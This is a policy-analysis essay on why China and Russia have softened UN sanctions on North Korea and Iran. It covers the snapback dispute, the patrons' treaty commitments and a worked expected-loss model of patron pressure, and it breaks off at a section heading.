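# Regime survival and nonproliferation in Chinese and Russian sanctions policy, and what it implies for joint action against a client state's AI project

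## The four states, the sanctions and the dispute

China and Russia are the main foreign backers of North Korea and Iran, whose nuclear programmes the UN Security Council has tried to curb since 2006. North Korea has nuclear weapons. Iran is not known to have any, but by 2025 it had enriched uranium close to weapons grade. Beijing and Moscow have long said they want neither country to have nuclear weapons, and they voted for the original UN sanctions on both. They have also repeatedly softened, delayed or blocked measures that might have threatened either government's hold on power. The dispute is over how to explain that record.

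A patron here is a stronger state that protects or sustains a weaker one, its client. A client depends on its patron but does not necessarily obey it. North Korea, for example, has tested nuclear bombs despite its patrons' public objections.

### The treaty and the veto

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main legal barrier to new nuclear-armed states. The five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them. These members have a right to civilian nuclear energy, but must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that their nuclear material stays in civilian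 use.

Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states today in *World nuclear forces*, so four hold weapons outside the treaty's terms. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, which the treaty permits on three months' notice. The other members have never settled whether it left lawfully. Iran joined in 1970 and is still a member.

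The NPT has no enforcement body. The IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006 and again on 9 September 2026, and the Council then decides how to respond. Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms. The other five are permanent: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the same five states that may keep nuclear weapons under the NPT. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. Abstaining does not block a decision, and the veto does not apply to procedural questions. The Council could therefore put Iran on its agenda on 27 October 2026 by 11 votes to 2, even though Russia and China voted against, as Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported.

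Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order every UN member to stop selling a country arms, freeze its officials' assets or cut off trade, and members are legally bound to comply. The United States and the European Union also impose their own sanctions, which are often harsher but don't legally bind China or Russia, although Washington can pressure a Chinese bank by threatening to shut it out of the dollar system. Because UN sanctions are decisions of substance, the Council can impose them on North Korea or Iran only if neither China nor Russia vetoes them.

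### The sanctions since 2006

For about a decade they did let them pass. China and Russia voted for every resolution in this chronology.

| Date | Client | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | North Korea | Five days after the first North Korean nuclear test, resolution 1718 banned trade in heavy weapons with the country and the sale of luxury goods to it, and froze the assets of listed people and firms |
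| July and December 2006 | Iran | Resolution 1696 demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. When it did not, resolution 1737 banned sales of sensitive nuclear and missile goods to it and froze assets |
| 2007 and 2008 | Iran | Resolution 1747 banned Iranian arms exports and resolution 1803 added travel bans; resolution 1835 repeated the earlier demands |
| June 2009 | North Korea | After a second test, resolution 1874 widened the arms embargo and created a panel of experts, independent specialists who report violations |
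| June 2010 | Iran | Resolution 1929 banned the sale of heavy weapons to Iran and Iranian work on missiles able to carry a nuclear warhead, and created a second panel |
| January and March 2013 | North Korea | Resolutions 2087 and 2094, after a rocket launch and a third test, tightened the rules on finance and cargo |
| July 2015 | Iran | Resolution 2231 endorsed the nuclear deal; the six earlier Iran resolutions lapsed in January 2016 |
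| March 2016 to December 2017 | North Korea | Six resolutions, after three more tests and a run of missile launches, extended the sanctions from arms to much of the country's foreign trade |

The Council has not tightened its sanctions on North Korea since December 2017. They remain in force, but a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the expert panel that monitored them. The sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through an unusual procedure, without a new vote to impose them.

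### How snapback works

Iran reached the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany. It accepted close inspection and limits on its nuclear programme, including a 3.67% ceiling on enrichment, in return for relief from UN sanctions. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and bombs use uranium enriched to about 90%.

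That left a problem for the Western governments. If Iran cheated later, restoring the sanctions would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators therefore had the Council vote on whether to continue the relief, not on whether to restore the sanctions. *UN Sanctions on Iran*, Sedehi's legal analysis from Oxford, describes the procedure. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of another's "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned automatically.

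A Russian or Chinese veto cannot stop sanctions from returning under this rule, because the vote is on a proposal to continue sanctions relief, which both countries want. Any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto that proposal, which is why Sedehi calls the mechanism a "reverse veto". By voting for resolution 2231 in 2015, Russia and China gave up, for the ten years the resolution was due to run, their ordinary power to block the return of UN sanctions on Iran.

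The deal was breaking down well before anyone used the clause. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in February 2021 it stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal. On 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany (the E3) gave notice under the clause. Neither a South Korean draft nor a Russian and Chinese one to prolong the relief won enough votes. On the evening of 27 September, New York time, the six old resolutions came back into force, at least according to the E3, the United States and UN officials. The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* lists the main effects as freezing Iranian assets abroad, halting arms deals with Tehran and penalising work on ballistic missiles.

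China and Russia hold that none of this happened. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative told the Council the day before, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. On their reading, resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, and the possibility of UN sanctions ended with it.

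The legal case against the notice of August 2025 has some substance. The deal set out a procedure for disputes: 15 days before a joint commission of the participants, 15 more before their foreign ministers, then an advisory board, and only after that a complaint to the Council. The E3 began this procedure in 2020, but the commission never met on the complaint and the later steps never took place. Since the deal is an annex to resolution 2231, China, Russia and Iran argue that this failure to complete the procedure made the notice void. The E3 can answer that the operative paragraph of the resolution mentions only a notice and a 30-day wait. But Sedehi points out that when Iran cut back its commitments in response to the American withdrawal, the E3 objected that Iran had not exhausted the same procedure.

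The other two arguments look weaker. One is that the E3 acted in bad faith because they went ahead even though Iran had signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September 2025. France replied in the Council that Iran had still not resumed cooperation or accounted for its enriched uranium. The other is that the E3 could not claim rights under the deal because they had failed to deliver the trade and finance it promised Iran. International lawyers call this the clean hands doctrine, and the International Court of Justice has generally been reluctant to decide cases on it.

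No court is likely to settle the dispute, and Russia and China can obstruct the sanctions without a ruling. A committee of all fifteen Council members runs the Iran sanctions by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects within ten days. Even the agenda of a meeting needs everyone's agreement. Either country can therefore stop the committee from adding a company to the list or taking up a violation. In September 2026 both vetoed a renewal of the mandate of the expert panel, whose members the Council had never managed to appoint. The snapback clause allowed the sanctions to be restored without Chinese and Russian consent, but running them still requires it. A state can cite the restored resolutions as law if it wants to apply them, or cite the two permanent members' denial that they exist if it does not.

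### The two programmes at the end of 2026

Published estimates of North Korea's warheads are inferred from how much plutonium and enriched uranium the country has probably made, and they have wide margins of error. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the arsenal at about 60 assembled warheads in its 2026 yearbook, with enough material for at least 90 in total. SIPRI researcher Vitaly Fedchenko said in *핵물질 증산에 커지는 북한 핵무기고* (2026), a July report by Voice of America's Korean service, that the first number is lower because the institute does not assume North Korea has turned all its material into weapons. SIPRI's estimate of the highly enriched uranium stock ranges from 330 to 1,860 kilograms, mostly because outsiders do not know the output of any plants other than the one at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site.

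David Albright, an American analyst who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, gave VOA a median estimate of 60 to 70 North Korean weapons for the end of 2025. His uranium estimate, about 2,200 kilograms, is higher than SIPRI's, but it covers everything North Korea has produced, without subtracting losses or material used in nuclear tests. He puts the country's capacity at 3 to 5 new weapons a year in about 2023 and about 10 a year by 2025 or 2026.

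Later evidence points the same way. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources. It told its board on 18 November 2026 that the country had built a further extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant between mid-September and late October. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) also quotes Kim Yo-jong, sister of the leader Kim Jong Un, calling the country's nuclear-armed status "absolute". Later that month, Kim Jong Un made his most significant inspection of warheads since 2023, according to *What Kim Jong Un’s latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* (Panda, 2026). On 2 December, Shin Seung-ki, of South Korea's state defence research institute, judged that the number of warheads North Korea could actually use had grown considerably (배, 2026, *北 운용 핵탄두 상당히 증가*).

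Iran's case is less clear. Before the twelve-day war of June 2025, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, but that this did not mean Iran had one. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. A second American and Israeli war began on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but there was still no settlement by mid-November.

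In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium, or of a further 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi had said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the more highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan, in central Iran. Iran has declared an enrichment plant there, but the IAEA has never visited it and does not know its exact location, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. However, Grossi told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring had detected no attempt to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, though he cautioned that nothing replaces access, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear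 sites*. Inspectors currently work at the Bushehr power station but at none of the bombed sites. The evidence therefore neither shows nor rules out an active Iranian bomb project.

### What the patrons have promised

China's only mutual defence treaty in force is the one it signed with North Korea on 11 July 1961. Under Article 2, if an attack by any state or group of states puts one party at war, the other must immediately give it military and other help by all means at its disposal. As worded, the article does not oblige China to join a war that North Korea starts. The treaty lasts until both sides agree to change or end it.

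Russia inherited a similar Soviet treaty, also from 1961, and let it lapse in 1996. A milder friendship treaty followed in 2000. In June 2024, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un restored the defence promise by signing a Comprehensive Strategic Partnership Treaty, which took effect that December. Its Article 4 is close to the Chinese wording but adds that help must accord with the UN Charter's article on self-defence and with both countries' own laws. The condition about domestic law leaves each government some room to decide what help it must give.

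Iran has nothing comparable from either patron. Its treaty with Russia, signed in January 2025 and in force since October 2025, has nearly the same title as the North Korean one, but Russia promises only not to help anyone who attacks Iran and to work for a settlement under the UN Charter. China and Iran declared a "comprehensive strategic partnership" in 2016 and signed a 25-year cooperation programme in March 2021. They have not published the programme's full text. Public accounts of it concern mainly energy, trade and investment, with some military cooperation, and neither government has claimed that it obliges them to defend each other.

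Do China and Russia care more about keeping these two governments in power than about denying them nuclear weapons, and if so, why? Would the same priorities stop the great powers from acting together against a dangerous AI project in a state that one of them protects?

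## What it means to rank a regime's survival above nonproliferation

The claim that China or Russia ranks a client's survival above nonproliferation can mean at least three things. Writers often switch between these meanings, though a fact that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Always first, weightier, or earlier in time

If a patron ranks survival absolutely above nonproliferation, it accepts no added risk to the client government, however small, for any progress in curbing its weapons, however large. A single clear exception would refute this reading. Many of China's votes for UN sanctions are compatible with it, though they look like exceptions. A ban on selling centrifuge parts slows a weapons programme without weakening the government's hold on power, so even a patron with an absolute ranking could vote for it. In *Hearing on China’s Relations with North Korea*, her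 2014 testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Kleine-Ahlbrandt used the term "acupuncture" for China's approach of cutting back trade with military uses while investing more in North Korean mines and infrastructure. Sanctions on the wider economy are a harder test. The resolutions of 2016 and 2017 reached much of North Korea's foreign trade, so the absolute reading can be right only if Beijing saw no risk to the regime in them or never meant to enforce them in full.

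A weighted ranking is less strict. Survival counts for more than nonproliferation, but a government will accept some risk of collapse if the risk is small enough or the gain on weapons is large enough. Most specialists seem to have this kind of ranking in mind. Kleine-Ahlbrandt told the commission that China did not want North Korea to have nuclear weapons but wanted instability on its periphery even less. Twelve years later, Brookings' *China is confronting new realities on the Korean Peninsula* (2026) takes much the same view, saying that China fears instability "more than a frozen nuclear reality".

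The same commentary also claims that Beijing is gradually adopting the sequence "stabilization first, then denuclearization later". A government could believe in that sequence and still care more about the weapons than about the regime, if it thought North Korea would disarm only after feeling secure. China's formula "no war, no instability, no nukes" can be read as both a ranking and a sequence. According to Kleine-Ahlbrandt, Chinese experts treat each item as more important than the next and as a precondition for it.

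The problem with the timing claim is that it sets no date for "later." Zhao (2020) pointed out in *China's Dilemmas over Stalled North Korean Denuclearization Talks* that once economic pressure eases, Pyongyang decides when, or whether, to disarm. A patron that keeps waiting for the right moment will behave the same way as one that values the regime's survival more than nonproliferation.

The word "stability" is also ambiguous. It can mean the absence of war and disorder at the border, or the survival of Kim Jong Un's government. A patron that wanted only to avoid war and disorder could accept a palace coup if someone took control of the army and the warheads the same day, but a patron committed to the present ruling group could not. Kleine-Ahlbrandt described Chinese policy as both "no instability" and "no regime change", so on her account Beijing holds both commitments. Still, evidence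 that Beijing wants a calm peninsula does not by itself show that it wants Kim to stay in power.

### What governments declare and what they choose

A government's stated ranking is the order of priorities it declares, while its revealed ranking is the order its choices imply when two aims conflict. China's statements on North Korea have changed a lot since 2013, but it is less clear that its choices have.

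After North Korea's third nuclear test, in February 2013, Xi Jinping began to list denuclearisation first among three things China insisted on, ahead of peace and stability and ahead of dialogue. Many Western officials thought the policy had changed. Kleine-Ahlbrandt's *China's North Korea Policy* (38 North, July 2013) reported that Chinese analysts said Xi was only restating the old policy more clearly, and that government analysts were surprised anyone thought otherwise. Beijing backed tighter sanctions that year, but it kept shielding North Korea from stronger ones, and in July it sent its vice-president to stand beside Kim at a military parade.

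By 2026 China had dropped the word "denuclearisation" from its public exchanges with North Korea. Xi's summit with Kim in Pyongyang ended without any mention of it, according to the Institute for Peace and Unification Studies (2026) at Seoul National University. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, noted that the two leaders' messages on the anniversary of their defence treaty also left it out. The foundation read the omission as acquiescence in North Korea's arsenal, though not as formal recognition of a nuclear-armed state. Russia has gone further. It once supported denuclearisation and sanctions enforcement, but now helps North Korea without regard for either, according to Brookings' *The new geopolitics of Asia and the prospects of North Korea diplomacy* (2026).

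A government's choices seem to be more trustworthy evidence of how it ranks regime survival and nonproliferation than its declarations are. But a choice is informative only if the two aims conflict and nothing else explains it. China's sanctions votes often have another explanation. Kleine-Ahlbrandt reported that Beijing supported sanctions partly in the hope of restraining the United States and its allies. Saalman (2013) similarly argued in *Why Beijing Stands by Pyongyang* that China is more likely to engage when it sees a credible threat of American attack. A Chinese vote for sanctions may therefore show how much Beijing fears an American war, but little about how much it opposes a North Korean bomb. Votes against sanctions are ambiguous too, since a government may oppose a measure only because it expects the measure to fail.

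### Why coercion endangers the regime

Regime survival and nonproliferation need not conflict. If a client's rulers regarded their nuclear programme as a bargaining chip, modest pressure or a decent offer might persuade them to give it up. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, and its government stayed in power. But Iran had no bomb to surrender, and it kept the right to enrich uranium.

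North Korea's rulers say their weapons keep them alive. In a 2017 paper for Brookings, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister involved in the nuclear talks of the early 2000s, recounts how closely they watched Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes in 2003. In 2011 France, Britain, the United States and others bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. *Rodong Sinmun*, North Korea's official newspaper, had already written in April that the "tragedies" of countries that disarmed under American pressure confirmed Pyongyang's "sensible and correct choice". Chinese experts tend to agree. Duchâtel and Schell found in a 2013 policy paper for SIPRI that these experts believed disarmament in Iraq and Libya had led inevitably to the collapse of both regimes.

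If the rulers are right that they need the weapons to stay in power, or at least sincerely believe it, they will give them up only when keeping them becomes more dangerous to their rule than losing them. Sanctions that only make the programme more expensive won't do that. The pressure has to threaten the regime itself, for instance by cutting off the fuel its army runs on or the money that keeps its elite loyal. Nobody outside knows exactly how much pressure the regime can survive, and the rulers may also misjudge it or gamble that their patron will relent first. Any pressure strong enough to make them disarm therefore has a real chance of bringing them down instead.

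A patron that fears its client's collapse will stop short of pressure that could cause it, even if it would be glad to see the weapons go. Zhao described Beijing as rejecting crippling sanctions meant to make Pyongyang choose between survival and disarmament. Kleine-Ahlbrandt heard a blunter version of the argument, that punishing pressure would weaken the regime and so make the main problem worse.

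Some measures could, in principle, limit proliferation without threatening the regime. Security guarantees could make the weapons less valuable to the rulers, and tight export controls could slow the programme without their consent. But guarantees work only if the rulers believe them, and export controls don't remove warheads that already exist.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A patron can put mild, heavy or extreme pressure on its client. At each level, the client's regime has some chance of collapsing and some chance of conceding, which here means giving up its weapons. If it does neither, it survives and keeps them.

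Let C be how bad the patron thinks a collapse would be, for whatever reasons, and N how bad it thinks the continuing weapons programme would be. A concession costs it nothing. The patron chooses the level of pressure with the lowest expected loss, meaning the average of the possible losses weighted by how likely each one is:

expected loss = (chance of collapse × C) + (chance of neither × N)

With N fixed at 100, the losses for three different patrons are:

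| Pressure | Collapse | Concession | Neither | Loss if C = 100 | Loss if C = 400 | Loss if C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1% | 5% | 94% | 95 | 98 | **104** |
| Heavy | 5% | 20% | 75% | 80 | **95** | 125 |
| Extreme | 20% | 45% | 35% | **55** | 115 | 235 |

The patron with C = 100 chooses extreme pressure. The patron with C = 400 chooses heavy pressure, with a loss of 0.05 × 400 + 0.75 × 100 = 95, and the patron with C = 1,000 chooses mild pressure. All three dislike the weapons equally, so an observer would be wrong to infer that the last patron doesn't mind the bomb from its repeated watering down of resolutions.

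The choice depends on the cost ratio, C divided by N. Moving from heavy to extreme pressure raises the risk of collapse by 15 percentage points and lowers the chance that the weapons programme simply continues by 40. That is worth doing if 0.15 × C is less than 0.40 × N, which means a cost ratio below about 2.7. Moving from mild to heavy pressure raises the risk of collapse by 4 points and lowers the chance that the programme continues by 19, which is worth doing if the ratio is below 4.75.

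The ratio also distinguishes a weighted ranking from an absolute one. The patron with C = 1,000 has a weighted ranking, so it would switch to heavy pressure if it came to see the weapons as a little over twice as bad, with N above about 211. A patron with an absolute ranking would not switch at any value of N.

A low N produces mild pressure just as a high C does. If the patron with C = 400 cared half as much about the weapons, its ratio would rise from 4 to 8 and it would move from heavy pressure to mild. Saalman thought something like this was true of China, which in her view saw proliferation as less of a threat to its interests than the United States did. An observer can therefore infer at most the ratio from a patron's conduct alone, and can't tell whether the patron greatly fears collapse or cares little about the weapons.

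### Disbelief in pressure

An observer cannot infer even the ratio without knowing what the patron expects pressure to achieve. If the collapse risks stay the same but the patron believes that the chance of a concession is 5% whatever it does, extra pressure only raises the risk of collapse. Each added point of that risk replaces a loss of N with a loss of C, so any patron with C above N will choose mild pressure.

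Given the chances in the table, a patron with C = 150 would choose extreme pressure, with a loss of 65. If it thinks sanctions can't move the client, its losses are 95.5 for mild pressure, 97.5 for heavy and 105 for extreme, so it chooses mild. It makes the same choice as the patron with C = 1,000, though it values the regime's survival far less. If the patron only doubts that sanctions will work, and puts the chance of a concession at 10% under heavy pressure and 15% under extreme, it chooses mild pressure at any ratio above 2.25, down from the original threshold of 4.75.

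Many Chinese officials and scholars express some form of doubt that sanctions will work. Fu wrote that sanctions could put North Korea under huge pressure but that it would not give up its nuclear development "just because of them". North Korea had carried out five nuclear tests by then, all after sanctions began. Fu also thought that the regime's collapse might not be realistic in the short term. Her position is close to pure disbelief in sanctions, because someone who expects the regime to withstand them has less reason to oppose them for fear that it will fall. However, she also wanted China to prevent any major turbulence on the peninsula.

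Fu's main example is Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons. At almost the same time, the US Treasury accused the bank of laundering North Korean money, and about $25 million of North Korea's funds was soon frozen. North Korea still attended a session of talks that November, but after more American financial sanctions in December it refused to return until Washington lifted them, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006. The following February it agreed to shut its reactor at Yongbyon, but refused to go ahead until it got the money back. It received the money in June 2007 and had shut the reactor by mid-July. Fu takes this as proof that sanctions wreck diplomacy. The case could equally support the opposite lesson, since North Korea wanted the frozen money badly enough to trade a reactor shutdown for it.

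Others put the same doubt more moderately. Kleine-Ahlbrandt summarised the conventional wisdom in Beijing as being that "no amount of pressure" would make Pyongyang disarm without fundamental American concessions. Wang (2016), in *Sanctions alone cannot rein in DPRK* in the state-owned *China Daily*, accepted sanctions as a way to bring North Korea back to negotiations but objected to using them without dialogue. This doubt is about sanctions on their own, which leaves room for combining them with an offer.

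The closest thing to a systematic count is *Chinese Views on Korean Unification* (York and Ze, 2025), a survey of 18 Chinese experts carried out in the first half of 2025 for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu. Respondents gave 14 answers that Beijing would see more American sanctions as unwelcome or as a threat to national security, and only one that it would see them as progress. Yet all 18 rated North Korea's complete denuclearisation as at least somewhat important for peace. The sample is tiny and probably skewed, since many scholars refused to take part, even anonymously, for fear of official scrutiny. A more serious limitation here is that York and Ze did not ask how likely sanctions were to work, so their results cannot show whether opposition came from doubt that sanctions would work or from fear for the regime. One respondent did volunteer that China's reluctance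 to offend Pyongyang had kept it from "reasonable and powerful policy options". That person evidently thought effective pressure existed and Beijing had chosen not to use it.

The evidence on Iran is thinner. INSS, an Israeli research institute, reported in 2022 that Beijing attributes both Tehran's and Pyongyang's pursuit of nuclear weapons to the threats they face, which would make more threats counterproductive. After talks in Beijing, Saeed Jalili, then Iran's nuclear negotiator, claimed that both sides agreed sanctions had "lost their effectiveness". But according to the Progressive Policy Institute, the Chinese foreign ministry's statement only called for diplomacy and flexibility.

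Doubt that sanctions work explains less of Russia's behavior. It could explain a refusal to impose new sanctions, but a government that merely thinks sanctions are useless has no need to break the ones it voted for.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Zhao said it was unknown whether Chinese experts truly expected inducements to disarm North Korea, or had settled on that hope because inducement was the only approach Beijing could accept. Both could be true, and three things suggest that the second is at least part of the explanation.

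Chinese experts' advice against putting heavy pressure on North Korea has persisted while the reasons for it have changed. Duchâtel and Schell found in 2013 that most Chinese specialists on North Korea thought a nuclear capability was its ultimate strategic goal. By 2020, according to Zhao, a popular view among influential experts was that Kim would trade the weapons away for enough security and economic benefit. These views are nearly opposite, and both came with the same advice, though they may have come from different people.

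Chinese analysts also seem to judge sanctions and engagement by different standards. They treat a nuclear test after sanctions as proof that sanctions fail. Yet few concluded that engagement fails when North Korea kept building weapons through years of Chinese trade and investment, or when Kleine-Ahlbrandt saw no sign, after three decades of Chinese coaxing, that it was willing to undertake structural economic reform. Duchâtel and Schell add that the engagement policy began as a response to the risk of collapse, and that the possibility of disarmament was an additional argument for it.

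Saalman noted that Beijing had worked to soften the wording of each round of sanctions, and predicted that it would cite the 2013 test as evidence that sanctions were ineffective. But because those sanctions were weak, we can't infer from their record what strong ones would have done.

None of this proves that the disbelief is a pretext. Better evidence would come from a case in which one of the quantities in the worked example changed and the others did not. If harsh pressure visibly extracted a concession from a comparable regime, a patron that had held back because it doubted such pressure would work should become more willing to try it, while a patron that had held back for fear of collapse should not, unless its cost ratio was already near a threshold.

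The reverse test would be to make collapse less likely or less frightening. For example, the United States and South Korea might offer to help with refugees or promise to keep American troops out of the North. Suppose some arrangement cut every collapse risk in the example to a fifth, while the chances of a concession stayed as in the original table. The patron with C = 1,000 would then move from mild to heavy pressure, because its expected loss would be 89 under heavy pressure and 96.8 under mild. A patron that put the chance of a concession at 5% regardless would not change its level of pressure. Chinese interest in such arrangements, followed by tougher sanctions, would be good evidence that fear of collapse had been the obstacle.

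*China's Unilateral Sanctions* (2012) calls China's opposition to sanctions at the UN "legendary", but the article is about the sanctions China itself imposes. So China probably doesn't think economic coercion is ineffective in general. It could still reasonably think that coercion works in a trade dispute but fails against a government that believes it is being asked to give up its guarantee of survival.

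A patron's enforcement of narrow export controls would help to show whether it places little value on nonproliferation. These controls don't rely on persuading Pyongyang and hardly endanger it, so a patron that seriously disliked the weapons should enforce them even if it feared collapse or doubted that sanctions work. In 2014 Kleine-Ahlbrandt found China's enforcement underwhelming. Private Chinese firms had significantly improved North Korea's ability to buy parts with both civilian and military uses, and when foreign governments asked for proof that Beijing was applying its own export ban, Chinese diplomats could not or would not supply it. Fear of collapse and doubts about sanctions don't explain this very well, but weak interest in nonproliferation or poor control over the firms might.

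These tests have become harder to apply since Russia began supplying North Korea on a large scale. O'Donnell (2026), in *Breaking the Korean Peninsula Nuclear Stalemate*, argues that Russian support and North Korea's reduced dependence on China have made it harder to coordinate sanctions and incentives. If Russia would replace much of what China withheld, Chinese pressure would be less likely to topple Kim or to change his policy. Russian supplies may now justify the doubts some Chinese officials already had about whether sanctions would work.

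## How much China and Russia want nonproliferation

A patron's conduct shows at most whether it fears its client's collapse more than it dislikes the client's weapons. Judging how strong that dislike is requires looking at how the two bombs would harm China and Russia. Both governments have reasons to oppose them, but most concern how other countries would react, and few concern the risk of being attacked.

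### What the bombs would cost them

Zheng Jiyong, a dean at Tianjin Foreign Studies University, gives a full Chinese list of these harms in his 2026 Brookings commentary on China's fear of instability. He argues that if the world came to treat North Korea's nuclear status as normal, South Korea and Japan would debate more intensely whether to build their own bombs. The United States would strengthen extended deterrence, its promise to protect allies with its own nuclear weapons, and American, Japanese and South Korean forces would work more closely together. He also expects the region's nonproliferation rules to weaken.

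North Korea can do this damage without threatening China, so Beijing can try to limit it without touching the weapons, for example by courting Seoul, which Zheng says it is doing. Part of the damage may even suit Beijing. In *Stabilizer or spoiler?* (Feltman, Whetsell and colleagues, October 2025), a written debate on China's role, Jennifer Hong Whetsell and Randall Schriver argued that Beijing would most like American troops to leave Korea and, if they stay, would next prefer that contained North Korean provocations keep them busy with the North and unavailable for use against China.

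A nuclear-armed Japan would probably be the worst of these outcomes for Beijing. But North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, and neither Japan nor South Korea has built one in the twenty years since. A Chinese official could conclude that American protection keeps both countries from building one and that tolerating Pyongyang has done less harm than people feared. The official could also worry that the risk is still rising, since Zheng reports growing calls in South Korea for the country to build its own bomb.

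The alliances have already tightened. The American, Japanese and South Korean leaders agreed on closer military cooperation at Camp David in 2023, and they might not undo this even if North Korea stopped making warheads. China's choice today depends on the further harm from letting the programme continue, which may be much smaller than the harm North Korea did by getting the bomb.

China and Russia also have an interest in protecting their privileged status under the NPT, as two of the five states that *The Nuclear Club* calls the "official nuclear club". Every additional nuclear power makes that club less exclusive. However, India, Pakistan and Israel have had nuclear weapons for decades, and the five have kept both their treaty status and their vetoes. The wish to keep the club exclusive probably explains why Beijing has never formally recognised North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state, since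 withholding recognition requires no sacrifice, but it seems too weak to explain much actual pressure.

Russia's clearest reason for wanting nonproliferation is that Iran and North Korea are close to its territory. Simon Saradzhyan points out in *Can Russia Somehow Benefit From Israel-Iran Conflict?* (Russia Matters, 2025) that only the Caspian Sea and Azerbaijan separate Russia from Iran, and says that a nuclear neighbour there has never been in Russia's interest. North Korea has a short land border with Russia. Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues write in *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation* (2024) that a war in Korea could turn nuclear close to Russian territory, and that even a serious crisis could bring in American missile defences.

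Saradzhyan wrote during the June 2025 war that a good outcome for Putin would be an Iran durably unable to make nuclear weapons but still under a government friendly to the Kremlin. Israeli bombing or American negotiation could achieve the first part, so Russia could sincerely want this outcome and do nothing to bring it about.

The war in Ukraine has also given Moscow reasons to prefer that the Iranian nuclear question stay unsettled. Dalton and colleagues think Russia calculates that a settlement would free the West to concentrate on Russia, and that Iran is more willing to help Russia fight while under sanctions. They read Russia's official 2023 foreign policy concept as giving nonproliferation a lower priority than before, though they aren't sure the change will last. The change is also incomplete, since Russia has not obstructed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where exporting countries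 agree on controls for nuclear trade. Russia's delegates there tend to come from Rosatom, the state nuclear company, which has a business to protect.

### Who loses most from a new bomb

*Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (Kroenig 2009) implies that neither patron is likely to care much about Iran getting nuclear weapons. It argues that a new bomb does the most harm to states that can project conventional force over its owner, meaning that they can send troops or aircraft there and fight. Once the country has nuclear weapons, an attack might end in nuclear war, so these states lose some of their freedom to use or threaten force. A state that could never have attacked loses little, and may even gain because the bomb restrains its more powerful rivals.

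Kroenig later tested his theory against what he calls political relationship theory, which holds that governments oppose their enemies getting nuclear weapons but worry less when their friends do. He found some support for both theories in the great powers' nonproliferation policies from 1945 to 2000, but significantly more for his own.

Kroenig applied the theory to Iran in *Bombs Away*, a February 2010 article in The New Republic. He wrote that neither China nor Russia could mount a major military operation in the Middle East, so an Iranian bomb would constrain the United States but leave them largely unaffected. He thought they might secretly welcome it. He argued that Beijing understood the danger and saw that it fell mainly on others, whereas Washington had been telling Beijing that it failed to appreciate the danger and put oil first. His argument relies on setting aside nuclear accidents,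 terrorism and war as extremely improbable, and it gives no weight to the reactions of neighbours that worry Zheng.

Four months later China and Russia voted for resolution 1929, the toughest of the Iran resolutions. The vote does little to refute Kroenig, who had said only that they were reluctant to back the harshest penalties, and the resolution did not restrict Iran's oil exports.

By the same logic, China should mind a North Korean bomb far more than an Iranian one. Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and could cross the border again, but a North Korea with warheads can resist Chinese threats and make any intervention much riskier. Consistent with this, China accepted sanctions on North Korea that went well beyond those on Iran. But North Korea had tested nuclear devices and Iran had not, which would explain the difference just as well.

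The trend over time is harder to explain with Kroenig's theory. China's armed forces are much stronger than they were in 2010, so its objection to new nuclear states within its reach should have grown. Instead, it has stopped mentioning North Korean denuclearisation in public. Russia's objections faded as it came to depend on North Korean and Iranian arms. Both changes seem to fit political relationship theory better, in which a friendly state's nuclear weapons matter less. Kroenig could reply that North Korea's existing arsenal already limits China's freedom to use force, so China has little more to lose from another ten warheads.

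### Great powers as enforcers

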